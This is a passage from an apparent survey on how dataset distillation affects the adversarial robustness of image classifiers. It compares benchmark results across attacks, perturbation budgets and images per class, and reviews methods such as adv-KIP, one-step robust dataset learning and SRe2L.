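Small distilled sets could instead make models less fragile, because a set with very few images per class (IPC) may only have room for coarse patterns, such as a typical background colour or the rough position of the object. *Towards Lossless Dataset Distillation via Difficulty-Aligned Trajectory Matching* (2023) compares synthetic images made to match the early part of an expert trajectory with images made to match the late part. Matching the early part captures easy patterns and works well at low IPC, where a few images are best used to model the most typical members of each class. Matching the late part adds finer detail and works better with more images.

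If the easy patterns are also large ones, they should withstand small attacks. An attack with a budget of 4/255 removes only about 16% of the strength of a pattern that shifts its pixels by 0.1, but it overwhelms a pattern that shifts them by 0.005. A network that has learned only the large pattern will misclassify many test images that the small one would have helped it classify correctly, but it gives the attacker less to reverse. This would fit the report by Wu and colleagues that smaller distilled sets often do better under attack than larger ones. It remains a conjecture that the easy patterns in distilled images are the robust ones, because a network can easily learn some patterns that are too faint for a person to see.

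## Whether models trained on distilled data are less robust than models trained on the full data

Researchers who propose robust distillation methods usually hold that ordinary distilled data leaves models vulnerable. Li and colleagues warn that heavy compression may hurt robustness. Lai and colleagues (2025) tested existing methods and report that models trained on CIFAR-10 data distilled by trajectory matching reach only 6.5% accuracy under attack at 1 IPC, 3.7% at 10 IPC and 2.0% at 50 IPC, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. But Wu and colleagues, who ran the broadest set of tests so far, conclude that models trained on distilled data are generally more robust than models trained on the original data, and that smaller distilled sets often produce more robust models than larger ones.

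Both sides' measurements appear to be correct. The two sides disagree mostly because they compare distilled data with different baselines. Whether models trained on distilled data are less robust also depends on the attack budget and the dataset.

### The largest benchmark

Wu and colleagues tested nine distillation methods. DC is the original gradient-matching method, and DSA adds random augmentations such as flips and crops to it. DM and IDM match distributions, and MTT and TESLA match trajectories. DREAM clusters the real images and uses representative ones as its targets. SRe2L recovers images from a trained network, and D4M generates them with a diffusion model.

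They applied all nine methods to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet at 1, 5, 10, 30 and 50 IPC, for 45 distilled sets per dataset. They used only SRe2L on ImageNet-1K and only MTT on six ten-class subsets of ImageNet. On each distilled set they trained five networks from scratch for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) and kept the version with the highest accuracy on the test images. Choosing by test accuracy makes clean accuracy look slightly better than it is.

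Most of the networks are small convolutional ones with three blocks, or four or five for larger images, but SRe2L uses the deeper ResNet-18 throughout. The CIFAR-10 model trained on the full data has 84.45% clean accuracy, which is typical of the small network, so comparing SRe2L with it probably mixes the effects of data and architecture.

The benchmark includes six attacks: FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack, CW (named after Carlini and Wagner), VMI-FGSM (an iterative form of FGSM that takes account of how the gradient varies) and Jitter (which uses a different loss). AutoAttack had budgets of 1/255 to 4/255, and the rest had 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The iterative attacks ran for ten iterations with a step size of 2/255, and Wu and colleagues report that five iterations gave much the same results.

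Some of the PGD figures are nonetheless too high. At 8/255, the CIFAR-100 model trained on the full data has 2.83% accuracy under PGD, 0.76% under the one-step FGSM and 0% under CW, so PGD missed some adversarial examples. The AutoAttack figures are more reliable, and the comparisons below use them except where they name another attack.

### The answer depends on the budget

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack gives the following accuracies for four of the nine methods and for the full data.

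| Training data for CIFAR-10 | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC, 1 IPC | 29.73% | 23.48% | 18.19% | 13.93% | 10.25% |
| DC, 50 IPC | 55.08% | 30.03% | 13.38% | 5.05% | 1.49% |
| MTT, 1 IPC | 45.74% | 29.25% | 16.41% | 8.32% | 3.88% |
| MTT, 50 IPC | 70.45% | 40.12% | 17.41% | 5.57% | 1.31% |
| IDM, 1 IPC | 46.14% | 32.28% | 20.82% | 12.46% | 6.98% |
| IDM, 50 IPC | 67.82% | 42.21% | 21.92% | 9.68% | 3.57% |
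| D4M, 1 IPC | 23.39% | 14.75% | 7.88% | 4.24% | 1.93% |
| D4M, 50 IPC | 69.81% | 43.00% | 21.77% | 9.45% | 3.50% |
| Full training set | 84.45% | 41.76% | 12.44% | 2.49% | 0.49% |

At a perturbation budget of zero, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, so the full-data model starts well ahead. It then loses accuracy faster than the models trained on distilled sets as the budget grows. It still beats nearly all of them at 1/255 but falls behind nearly all of them at 2/255. The table counts these comparisons over all nine methods and five sizes, and its last column compares the largest and smallest distilled sets of each method.

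| Budget | Distilled sets that beat the full data, of 45 | Methods for which 50 IPC beats 1 IPC, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 3 | 9 |
| 2/255 | 43 | 5 |
| 3/255 | 45 | 2 |
| 4/255 | 45 | 1 |

The two exceptions at 2/255 are SRe2L and D4M at 1 IPC. Their clean accuracies are only 13.49% and 23.39%, so an attack can't lower them much.

The lead of the distilled sets over the full data at 2/255 is partly real. A model trained on IDM's set at 5 IPC has 54.45% clean accuracy and keeps 25.85% under attack. That is more than twice the full-data model's 12.44% and well above the 10% that a model would get by giving every image the same label. At 4/255 the lead means much less. Only two of the 45 distilled sets exceed 10%, DC and DM at 1 IPC, with 10.25% and 11.17%. A model that always gave the same label would beat the other 43, and would beat the full-data model by more than nine points. The models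 trained on the two best sets may have partly drifted towards such a constant answer. Accuracy broken down by class would show whether they have.

At 8/255, the common budget on CIFAR-10, none of the ordinary distilled sets gives useful robustness. The highest accuracy under PGD is 4.44%, for DM at 1 IPC. A paper that reports results at larger budgets can therefore be right that distilled data leaves models almost defenceless, even though Wu and colleagues are also right that models trained on this kind of data are more robust than those trained on the original.

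An earlier experiment in *A Comprehensive Study on Dataset Distillation* found a similar crossing with a different attack, DeepFool. It tested models trained with DSA, DM, MTT and IDC, a gradient-matching method that packs several low-resolution images into each stored one, and plotted their accuracy against perturbation strength. On CIFAR-10, the DSA, DM and MTT models were more accurate than the full-data model once the perturbation was strong enough. On CIFAR-100, only the DSA and DM models were.

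The same study reports that MTT was always the least robust method on both datasets. This is hard to reconcile with the CIFAR-10 result, in which MTT eventually became more robust than the full-data model and IDC did not. Because the study gives its robustness results only as curves, it is stronger evidence that the curves cross than it is for any ranking of the methods.

### Other datasets

CIFAR-100 looks even more favourable to distillation. At 1/255, models trained on 43 of the 45 distilled sets beat the full-data model, and at 2/255 all of them do. But the full-data model is surprisingly fragile here. Its accuracy falls from 55.74% to 7.26% at 1/255, while the CIFAR-10 model loses only about half its accuracy at that budget. Part of the advantage of distilled data on CIFAR-100 therefore comes from a weak baseline, and the comparison is worth repeating with full-data models trained in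 other ways.

On Tiny ImageNet, models trained on distilled data rarely have higher robust accuracy than the model trained on the full data. At a perturbation size of 1/255, the full-data model has 9.65% robust accuracy, and only two distilled sets do better, SRe2L and D4M, both at 50 images per class. At 2/255 it has 1.74%, and five of the 45 distilled sets do better, the best reaching 2.14%. At 3/255 every model is below 1%, so the differences hardly matter.

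Results on the ImageNet subsets resemble those on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, which has ten easily distinguished classes at 128 by 128 pixels, the model trained on the full data has 53.4% accuracy at a perturbation size of 1/255, compared with 39.4% for the model trained on MTT data at 50 IPC. At 2/255 the two are nearly equal, at 17.6% and 18.0% respectively. At 3/255 the model trained on distilled data is more accurate, with 8.2% against 3.8%.

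On ImageNet-1K, the model trained on the full data resists weaker attacks somewhat better than the one trained on SRe2L data with 50 images per class, but both have almost no accuracy under AutoAttack. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, the full-data model keeps 7.11% accuracy under FGSM and 2.65% under PGD, while the SRe2L model keeps 0.60% and 0.07%. Wu and colleagues accordingly describe the robustness of SRe2L on this dataset as relatively low. Under AutoAttack, the full-data model keeps 0.00% and the SRe2L model 0.01%.

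### More images per class

Wu and colleagues report that robustness declines as the number of images per class (IPC) rises, and suggest that a smaller distilled set may yield a more robust model. In the table above, however, the effect depends on attack strength. All nine methods have higher robust accuracy at 50 IPC than at 1 IPC under a 1/255 attack, but eight of the nine have lower accuracy at 50 IPC under a 4/255 attack. The extra images make a model more accurate on clean inputs, and under a very weak attack it keeps enough of that gain to stay ahead. Stronger attacks remove the gain and usually leave the model less accurate than one trained at 1 IPC.

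D4M is the exception at 4/255. Its robust accuracy at 2/255 also rises steadily with more images per class (IPC), from 7.88% at 1 IPC to 21.77% at 50 IPC. SRe2L's robust accuracy at 2/255 mostly rises too. Both methods produce very inaccurate models at 1 IPC, so adding images improves the models on nearly every measure.

These mixed results may explain why *A Comprehensive Study on Dataset Distillation* found no strong relationship between robustness and images per class. If models trained on larger sets are more accurate under weak perturbations but less accurate under strong ones, no set size is consistently more robust across the whole range.

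Lai and colleagues' figures agree well with the benchmark's at 4/255, the only perturbation budget they share. Both columns below are for trajectory matching on CIFAR-10 at that budget. The clean accuracies show that the experiments used different training settings, so only the direction of change is comparable.

| Images per class | Lai and colleagues: clean, robust | Wu and colleagues: clean, robust |
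|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.6%, 6.5% | 45.74%, 3.88% |
| 10 | 54.0%, 3.7% | 60.98%, 2.47% |
| 50 | 62.7%, 2.0% | 70.45%, 1.31% |
| Full training set | | 84.45%, 0.49% |

In both experiments, clean accuracy rises and robust accuracy falls as the distilled set grows. The full training set, in the last row, gives the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy. As the distilled set grows, then, the models trained on it become more like the full-data model, including in their vulnerability. This is expected, because exact distillation would reproduce the full-data model's robust accuracy.

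The figures are evidence that trajectory matching, as normally practised, recovers the accuracy of the original data without recovering or creating any protection against adversarial attacks. The fall in robust accuracy from 6.5% to 2.0% is not evidence that compression harms robustness, because the 6.5% belongs to the most compressed set.

### Drop rate and robust accuracy can disagree

Wu and colleagues base most of their general statements on the drop rate, the share of clean accuracy lost under attack. Distilled data compares better with full data on drop rate than on robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 1/255, the drop rate is 50.6% for the full data, higher than for any of the 45 distilled sets, but robust accuracy is also higher for the full data than for 42 of them.

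At that budget, MTT at 50 IPC keeps 56.9% of its 70.45% clean accuracy, which leaves a robust accuracy of about 40.1%. The full-data model keeps 49.4% of its 84.45% clean accuracy, which leaves about 41.8%. The distilled model's robust accuracy is slightly lower only because its clean accuracy is lower. It keeps a larger share of its correct answers under attack, so the gap doesn't show greater fragility. Someone deploying the model, however, cares how many inputs it classifies correctly under attack, which the drop rate doesn't measure.

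Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *BEARD*, propose scoring robustness differently, as a game between a defender, who chooses a distillation method and trains models on distilled datasets of several sizes, and an attacker, who has a set of attacks and budgets. They test DC, DSA, DM, MTT, IDM and BACON (a Bayesian method) at 1, 10 and 50 IPC on the CIFAR datasets and Tiny ImageNet. The attacks are FGSM, PGD, CW, DeepFool and AutoAttack, and the benchmark also covers adversarial training on distilled data.

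The game uses two quantities. The attack success rate (ASR) of an attack $a$ on a model $m$ is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly before the attack and wrongly after it:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(m,a)=\Pr\big[m(x)=y\ \text{and}\ m(a(x))\neq y\big].$$

The attack success time (AST) is the average time the attacker needs to produce a successful adversarial example. The defender wins if the average success rate, divided by the highest one, is below a threshold $\gamma$, and the average success time, divided by the longest one, is above a threshold $\beta$. Zhou and colleagues give neither threshold a value. They serve only to define what winning means, and the scores come from three formulas:

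$$\mathrm{RR}=100\left[1-\frac{\operatorname{mean}\,\mathrm{ASR}}{\max\,\mathrm{ASR}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{AE}=100\,\frac{\operatorname{mean}\,\mathrm{AST}}{\max\,\mathrm{AST}},$$

$$\mathrm{CREI}=\alpha\,\mathrm{RR}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{AE}.$$

RR is the robustness ratio, AE is the attack efficiency ratio, and CREI is the comprehensive robustness-efficiency index, where $\alpha$ sets the weights of RR and AE. The means and maxima run over models and attacks. Despite the name, a high AE is good for the defender, because it means successful attacks take a long time.

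If an attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, the ASR is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. It measures the percentage points lost rather than the share of accuracy lost, so when an attack reduces every model's accuracy to zero, models with higher clean accuracy have a higher ASR. For example, if three models have clean accuracies of 30%, 50% and 70% and all fall to zero under one attack, their mean ASR is 50%, the highest is 70%, and RR is about 29. If three models each have 70% clean accuracy and keep 35% under attack, each has an ASR of 35%, so the mean equals the maximum and RR is zero.

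That absurd ranking disappears if the maximum is taken over all six models. The worthless three still score 29, and the robust three score 50. RR therefore measures a model's place within a particular pool, and adding or removing one very fragile model can change every model's score. Zhou and colleagues define the pool as models trained on distilled data, so their scores are suited to comparing distillation methods, but we can't use them to tell whether distillation itself has raised or lowered robustness.

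Including attack time in CREI is also debatable. A slow but reliable attack still succeeds, and the time depends on the hardware and the attack chosen. FGSM, for example, computes one gradient per image whether or not the model is robust. A defender could improve the time score, and therefore CREI, without the model classifying any more images correctly under attack.

Wu and colleagues test distilled sets in five IPC settings, although Zhou and colleagues criticise this earlier benchmark for using only one. The benchmark reports each setting separately, whereas RR and CREI can merge several sizes into one score. Merging makes a leaderboard easier to read, but it hides the reversal described above, in which more images help against a weak attack and hurt against a stronger one.

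### Augmentation, downsampling and clustering

Many recent distillation methods get part of their clean accuracy from additions unrelated to their matching objective. Wu and colleagues changed three of these additions one at a time, on CIFAR-10 with 10 images per class, and attacked the resulting models with a perturbation budget of 2/255.

The augmentation experiments compared DSA, which picks one of six operations at random each time, with versions of DSA restricted to a single operation and with DC, which uses no augmentation.

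| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (DC) | 46.07% | 16.00% |
| Cutout only | 48.02% | 16.41% |
| Crop only | 48.48% | 16.73% |
| Colour only | 48.14% | 17.87% |
| Scale only | 47.04% | 18.14% |
| Rotate only | 46.66% | 18.45% |
| All six (DSA) | 52.93% | 19.11% |
| Flip only | 49.16% | 21.76% |

Flipping images left to right helps most, and gives higher robust accuracy than using all six operations together. Cropping and cutout, which blanks out part of an image, are clearly the weakest operations in the table, but they make very little difference compared with no augmentation. Robust accuracy is slightly higher with them under AutoAttack and CW, and slightly lower under PGD. Wu and colleagues conclude that cropping and cutout harm robustness, but it would be more accurate to say that they don't provide the benefit that the other augmentations do.

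The results for augmentation as a whole are also mixed. DSA has higher robust accuracy than DC at 10 IPC but lower at 30 IPC (12.89% against 15.78%). *A Comprehensive Study on Dataset Distillation* tested DM, MTT and IDC with and without DSA's augmentation, and found that the augmentation improved robustness slightly in each case.

Downsampling, which IDC uses to fit several images into one, has a much larger effect. With a factor of 2, each stored image holds four images at half the width and height, and with a factor of 4 it holds sixteen images of 8 by 8 pixels.

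| Downsampling factor | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.81% | 21.27% |
| 2 | 62.06% | 20.53% |
| 3 | 63.54% | 14.88% |
| 4 | 61.21% | 8.91% |

A downsampling factor of 2 raises clean accuracy by ten points and lowers robust accuracy by less than one. Factors of 3 and 4 add almost nothing more to clean accuracy and greatly reduce robustness, until the model does worse under attack than one that always gives the same answer. Wu and colleagues suspect that too much downsampling removes important information from the images. They may be right, but a higher factor also gives the network many more training images, which could affect the results too. One could separate the two effects by lowering the resolution while keeping the number of training images fixed.

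Clustering affects robustness least. When DREAM uses between 32 and 256 clusters, clean accuracy varies from 58.61% to 63.28%, but robust accuracy stays between 20.56% and 21.88%. Better-chosen targets make the trained models more accurate on clean data without noticeably changing their robustness.

These experiments show that models with similar clean accuracy can differ widely in robustness, so clean accuracy alone is a poor guide to which distilled set will train a robust model. Several distilled sets for CIFAR-10 train models with about 61% clean accuracy, but the models' robust accuracy at 2/255 is 8.91% for IDC with a factor of 4, 12.95% for DSA at 50 IPC, 17.95% for MTT at 10 IPC and 20.53% for IDC with a factor of 2.

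### Other architectures

Nearly all the comparisons with full data use one small network. Wu and colleagues also trained ResNet-18, VGG11 and MobileNet on data they had distilled with that network, and attacked these models with PGD and CW at 2/255. These models are generally less robust than the small network. With MTT on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 keeps 11.08% accuracy under PGD at 1 IPC, 5.37% at 10 IPC and 7.08% at 50 IPC. The small network keeps 16% to 18% at these sizes, even under the stronger AutoAttack.

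DC gives the most extreme result. A ResNet-18 trained on its CIFAR-10 images has about 18% to 23% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under PGD at all three dataset sizes. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because such a small, unaugmented set is too simple for a network that large. The small network trained on the same images is among the more robust models in the benchmark, so DC's robustness depends on the network as well as the images.

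Within most of these combinations, larger sets again do worse under attack, with exceptions such as MobileNet with DSA on CIFAR-10. The experiment shows that robustness transfers poorly from one network to another. But it includes no full-data models for the three architectures, so we can't tell from it whether a ResNet-18 trained on distilled data is more or less robust than one trained on all of CIFAR-10.

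### What "erosion" can correctly mean

Models trained normally on distilled data are much less robust than adversarially trained models, but so are models trained normally on the original data, as the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues showed. The gap comes mostly from leaving out adversarial training. It is the right gap for judging whether a robust distillation method has succeeded, but calling it erosion blames compression for a lack of robustness that was there before the data was compressed.

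Compared with ordinary training on the full data, distillation does not erode robustness on CIFAR-10 at perturbation sizes of 2/255 and above. At 1/255, models trained on distilled data usually have lower robust accuracy, but this is because their clean accuracy is lower. They keep a larger share of their correct answers under attack than the full-data model does.

Tiny ImageNet gives the best evidence of a real loss of robustness. Under attack at 1/255, the full-data model keeps 24.9% of its correct answers. At 50 IPC, eight of the nine distillation methods train models that keep a smaller share, and the ninth, SRe2L, is ahead by a fraction of a point. MTT keeps only a tenth, falling from 26.16% clean accuracy to 2.61% robust accuracy. Seven of the eight, including MTT, are also less accurate than the full-data model, both on clean images and under attack. The eighth, D4M, keeps almost the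 same share as the full-data model and is more accurate in both conditions. At 1 IPC, all nine methods keep a larger share than the full-data model, but their clean accuracies are very low, between 2% and 11%. As the distilled set grows from 1 to 50 IPC, most methods therefore go from losing a smaller share of their correct answers than the full-data model to losing a larger one, while their clean accuracy remains far below the full-data model's.

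Even this comparison leaves the cause uncertain, because models of such different accuracy may differ in robustness for reasons unrelated to distillation. *A Comprehensive Study on Dataset Distillation* mentions training all models to the same accuracy before attacking them, but rejects this as unfair to methods that can reach high accuracy and tests the best model from each method instead. That is sensible for ranking methods, but equal accuracy would be more informative for isolating the effect of distillation. One could stop training on the full CIFAR-10 early, at about 61% clean accuracy, and attack the resulting model alongside models trained on distilled data that reach the same accuracy. Wu and colleagues include no such model, and no models trained on a few randomly chosen real images. The higher robustness they measured at 2/255 could therefore come from the synthetic images, from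 the small number of examples, or from the network not having learned the fine detail an attacker exploits.

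## Direct approaches: optimizing a dataset for robustness and adding adversarial training

The most direct way to put robustness into a distilled set is to add an attack to the two-level objective of ordinary distillation. As before, $D$ is the real training set, $S$ is the synthetic one, and $\theta_S$ stands for the weights that ordinary training on $S$ produces. Xue, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization*, write the resulting problem with three levels:

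$$S^{*}=\arg\min_{S}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta_S,x+\delta,y)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta_S=\arg\min_{\theta}L(S,\theta).$$

The condition on the right means that the network is trained on $S$ without any attack. The maximum is that network's highest loss on real images under attack, and the outer minimization changes the pixels of $S$ to lower it. Adversarial training also minimizes a maximum, but it adjusts the weights directly, while here the weights can change only through changes to $S$.

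Solving this exactly takes a lot of computation. Suppose training on $S$ takes 1,000 steps and attacking a batch of real images takes ten rounds of PGD. A single update of the pixels then needs 1,000 training steps, ten rounds of PGD and a backward pass through all 1,000 steps, so 5,000 updates would need five million training steps, plus the attacks and backward passes. The adversarial examples must also be recomputed after every update, because changing the pixels changes the trained network and its weaknesses.

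In this example the attack takes little of the compute, and the pixel gradient doesn't have to pass through it. If $\delta$ is the worst allowed perturbation, a small change in the weights affects the worst-case loss just as it affects the loss at that fixed $\delta$ (Danskin's theorem), so an algorithm can hold the adversarial images fixed while it computes the gradient. Most of the compute goes to the inner training run. Matching methods avoid that run by comparing gradients or features, but this leaves them without a fully trained model to attack. The researchers who first tried to optimize a dataset for robustness therefore needed a way to obtain that model with less compute.

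### Replacing the training run with a formula

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, replaced the network with kernel regression, whose best fit has an exact formula. If $X_S$ holds the synthetic images and $Y_S$ their labels, the prediction for a new image $x$ is

$$f_S(x)=K(x,X_S)\,K(X_S,X_S)^{-1}\,Y_S.$$

The kernel $K$ measures how similar two images are. The first factor compares $x$ with every synthetic image, and the second corrects for similarities among the synthetic images themselves. Tsilivis and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel, which counts two images as similar if a change in a network's weights moves the outputs for both in the same way:

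$$k(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta).$$

For an infinitely wide network this kernel stays constant during training, and the formula gives the predictions of the fully trained network. Nguyen and colleagues had already used this shortcut for ordinary distillation, in a method called KIP (kernel inducing points). Tsilivis and colleagues added the attack and called the result adv-KIP:

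1. Take a sample of real training images as the starting point for $S$.
2. Draw a separate batch of real images.
3. Attack the kernel classifier on that batch with several rounds of PGD.
4. Change the pixels and labels of $S$ to lower the classifier's loss on the attacked batch.
5. Return to the second step, and stop when robust accuracy on held-out images no longer rises.

The optimized sets were large, from 5,000 to 40,000 images, because the aim was robustness rather than compression. On MNIST, 5,000 images gave a kernel classifier 96.31% clean accuracy and 76.62% under PGD with a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, 40,000 images gave 60.14% clean accuracy and 36.30% under PGD at 8/255. Sets made with ordinary KIP gave almost no robustness on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack was 2.50% with 1,000 images and 0.10% with 10,000. The improvement therefore came from the changed objective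 and not from the kernel.

The next test was whether ordinary networks would also become robust when trained on these images. The table compares their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with those of adversarially trained networks of the same design.

| Network and training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, adv-KIP images | 72.10% | 67.03% | 0.00% |
| Small convolutional network, adversarial training | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |
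| VGG11, adv-KIP images | 74.88% | 53.18% | 0.27% |
| VGG11, adversarial training | 69.69% | 24.88% | 24.09% |
| ResNet20, adv-KIP images | 81.53% | 0.20% | 0.00% |
| ResNet20, adversarial training | 73.95% | 39.17% | 35.35% |

Ordinary training on the optimized images gives the first two networks more than twice the accuracy under PGD that adversarial training does, but AutoAttack shows that this robustness is false. Even at 4/255, none of the networks trained on adv-KIP images keeps more than about 6% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is less than they would get by always predicting the same class.

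This is gradient masking, but it lacked one of the usual warning signs, because PGD lowered the small network's accuracy slightly more than FGSM did, as it should. Only the comparison with AutoAttack exposed the problem. Tsilivis and colleagues ran its four attacks separately on the small network. PGD with the standard loss left 66.33% accuracy. PGD with the rescaled loss and FAB each left 0.00%, and the gradient-free Square Attack left 0.03%. The network had adversarial examples around nearly every image, but with the standard loss its gradients did not lead PGD to them.

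They trace the failure to overconfidence. Suppose a network's outputs are 100 for the correct class, 40 for its closest rival and 0 for the third. The gradient of the standard loss is proportional to the probability that the network gives to wrong classes, here about $e^{-60}$, or $10^{-26}$. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient need not stop it, but at such sizes rounding errors can erase or distort the direction. AutoAttack's second loss divides the lead of the correct class by the gap between the first and third outputs:

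$$-\frac{100-40}{100-0}=-0.6.$$

Dividing every output by ten leaves this value unchanged, so overconfidence alone cannot flatten it.

The training curves fit this explanation. The small network's accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 epochs, when its training loss had already reached zero. From then on, the gradients on correctly classified test images shrank towards zero while the loss on misclassified ones grew. Adversarial training, by contrast, lowered the loss on both groups at the same time. Tsilivis and colleagues also tried building the set with AutoAttack's rescaled loss, and with a loss that balances clean and robust accuracy. Neither helped, and accuracy under AutoAttack stayed below 4%.

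Tsilivis and colleagues found the same failure with the robustified images that Ilyas and colleagues had released. Four networks trained on those images kept 27% to 64% accuracy under PGD with a Euclidean budget of about 0.5, but only 0.2% to 7% under AutoAttack. They did not repeat the original test on a ResNet-50, which had passed checks for gradient masking, but their result still weakens the claim that the robustified images make networks robust in general.

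### Replacing the training run with a single step

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Dataset Learning*, kept a real network and shortened its training. They point out that tens of thousands of gradient steps are needed to approximate the inner solution, and that storing all of them for the backward pass would exhaust the computer's memory. They therefore kept only one step:

$$\theta'=\theta-\gamma\,\nabla_\theta L(S,\theta),$$

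where $\gamma$ is the learning rate. The synthetic set starts as a copy of the real one, and every image keeps its label. For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. Train the network for one step on the synthetic images.
2. Attack the updated network on the matching real images with ten rounds of PGD.
3. Move every synthetic pixel by 0.5/255 in the direction that would have made the training step leave a lower loss on the attacked images.

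The third step is close to gradient matching. Write $L_{\text{adv}}$ for the loss on the attacked images. For a small learning rate,

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta')\approx L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)-\gamma\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta L(S,\theta).$$

To lower the left side, the algorithm must increase the product of the two gradients on the right. It changes the synthetic images until an ordinary training step on them resembles a step of adversarial training. The approximation covers only one training step, so it cannot account for how a long training run on the finished set will behave.

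Wu, Li and colleagues support the full objective with a theorem about a linear classifier. One feature equals the label with probability $p$ and its negative otherwise, so it always has size 1. The other $d$ features are noisy, with a small average $\mu$ in the direction of the label. If $\mu\ge 4/\sqrt d$ and $p\le 0.975$, ordinary training on the original data gives more than 99% clean accuracy, but less than 0.2% under an attack that can move each feature by $2\mu$. With 10,000 weak features, for example, $\mu$ can be 0.04, so an attack of 0.08 is enough. The best robust dataset keeps the strong feature and sets all the weak ones to a constant. A classifier trained on it has accuracy $p$, both on clean data and under any attack smaller than 1. It loses a little clean accuracy because the weak features were useful. The theorem describes the exact solution of the three-level problem, but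 doesn't guarantee that the one-step algorithm will find it.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on each candidate dataset with ordinary training and attacked it with AutoAttack. They built a separate dataset for each budget, so most rows have two clean accuracies.

| Training images | Clean, set for 2/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | Clean, set for 4/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
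| Original images | 93.23% | 6.28% | 93.23% | 0.02% |
| Saved adversarial examples of an ordinary network | 84.66% | 48.21% | 80.48% | 17.86% |
| Saved adversarial examples of a robust network | 86.06% | 10.51% | 85.83% | 0.21% |
| Robustified images of Ilyas and colleagues | 77.53% | 36.36% | 78.61% | 14.56% |
| Optimized images of Wu, Li and colleagues | 87.19% | 54.74% | 85.55% | 26.79% |

Unlike the robustness from adv-KIP, this robustness persists under AutoAttack. Robust accuracy also exceeds the 10% that a classifier would get by always giving the same answer, though it halves when the perturbation budget rises from 2/255 to 4/255, which is only half the usual budget. On Tiny ImageNet, training on the optimized images gave 25.43% accuracy under PGD at 2/255 but only 15.71% under AutoAttack, and clean accuracy was about ten points lower than with the original images. Wu, Li and colleagues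 also report that the images, which they made using ResNet-18, transfer reasonably well to ResNet-34 and ResNet-50.

Their result for the robustified images is hard to reconcile with that of Tsilivis and colleagues. Both groups used the released images and AutoAttack at 4/255, but Wu, Li and colleagues measured 14.56% accuracy, while the best of Tsilivis and colleagues' four networks reached 4.65%. The groups used different networks and trained them differently. Tsilivis and colleagues trained new networks for up to 2,000 epochs, whereas Wu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one that already worked, using random crops, flips and a penalty on large weights. Shorter training with such a penalty may keep a network from becoming overconfident, although neither group tested this. Robust accuracy depends on the training procedure as well as the images, so a robust dataset ought to come with training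 instructions.

A more basic objection is that the network has already learned from the original images before it is fine-tuned on the optimized ones, so the optimized set supplements the original data instead of replacing it. Starting from an ordinary network may also explain why saved adversarial examples of such a network did so well, since they target weaknesses the network has when fine-tuning begins. Training from random weights on the optimized images alone would be a fairer test of a distilled set.

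The other objection is size, since the main set has as many images as the original and so compresses nothing. Wu, Li and colleagues acknowledge this and call dataset distillation a related but separate topic. They also tested smaller sets. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the original number, clean accuracy fell about four points to 83.26%, and accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 fell about seventeen points to 37.69%. Even this reduced set has 500 images per class, ten times as many as the largest distilled sets in the benchmarks. The one-step method may lose much more robustness at 10 or 50 images per class.

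The time savings are more convincing. Building the CIFAR-10 set took about two hours on one GPU and fine-tuning took at most ten minutes, while Wu, Li and colleagues say adversarial training takes more than a day on the same hardware. They did not compare robustness with adversarial training because it produces a model, not a dataset. Tsilivis and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet20 keeps 35.35% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, more than the optimized images give at half that perturbation budget. The networks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the faster method gives up much of the robustness of adversarial training.

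### SRe2L and its three steps

Neither approach has produced robust sets of ten or fifty images per class. Another option is to make the network behind a working distillation method robust. SRe2L, named after its three steps, *Squeeze, Recover and Relabel* (Yin, Xing and Shen, 2023), looks well suited to this because it trains that network separately from making the images.

The squeeze step trains a network on the real data in the ordinary way, giving weights $\theta_D$. This network is the teacher for the other two steps. For ImageNet-1K, Yin and colleagues skipped this training and used publicly available ResNets with 69.76% and 76.13% accuracy.

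The recover step freezes the teacher and optimizes the synthetic images, without looking at any real ones. *Hard Labels In!* (2025), a study of the labels used in such methods, describes two goals for this step. The teacher should assign each image to its intended class, and the images should produce the same internal statistics as the real data. Written as a single loss for images $\tilde x$ with labels $y$, this is

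$$\min_{\tilde x}\;L(\theta_D,\tilde x,y)+\lambda\sum_{l}\Big(\big\|\mu_l(\tilde x)-\mu_l^{D}\big\|_2+\big\|\sigma_l^{2}(\tilde x)-\sigma_l^{2,D}\big\|_2\Big).$$

Here $\mu_l(\tilde x)$ and $\sigma_l^2(\tilde x)$ are the averages and variances of the features entering the teacher's normalisation layer $l$, and $\mu_l^D$ and $\sigma_l^{2,D}$ are the values the layer recorded during the squeeze step. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two goals. The optimization works on random crops of the images.

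The relabel step takes many random crops of each finished image, passes them through the teacher, and stores the teacher's full list of class probabilities for each crop. This way, a crop showing only grass does not have to be labeled "dog". A new network, the student, then trains on the crops to reproduce these probabilities.

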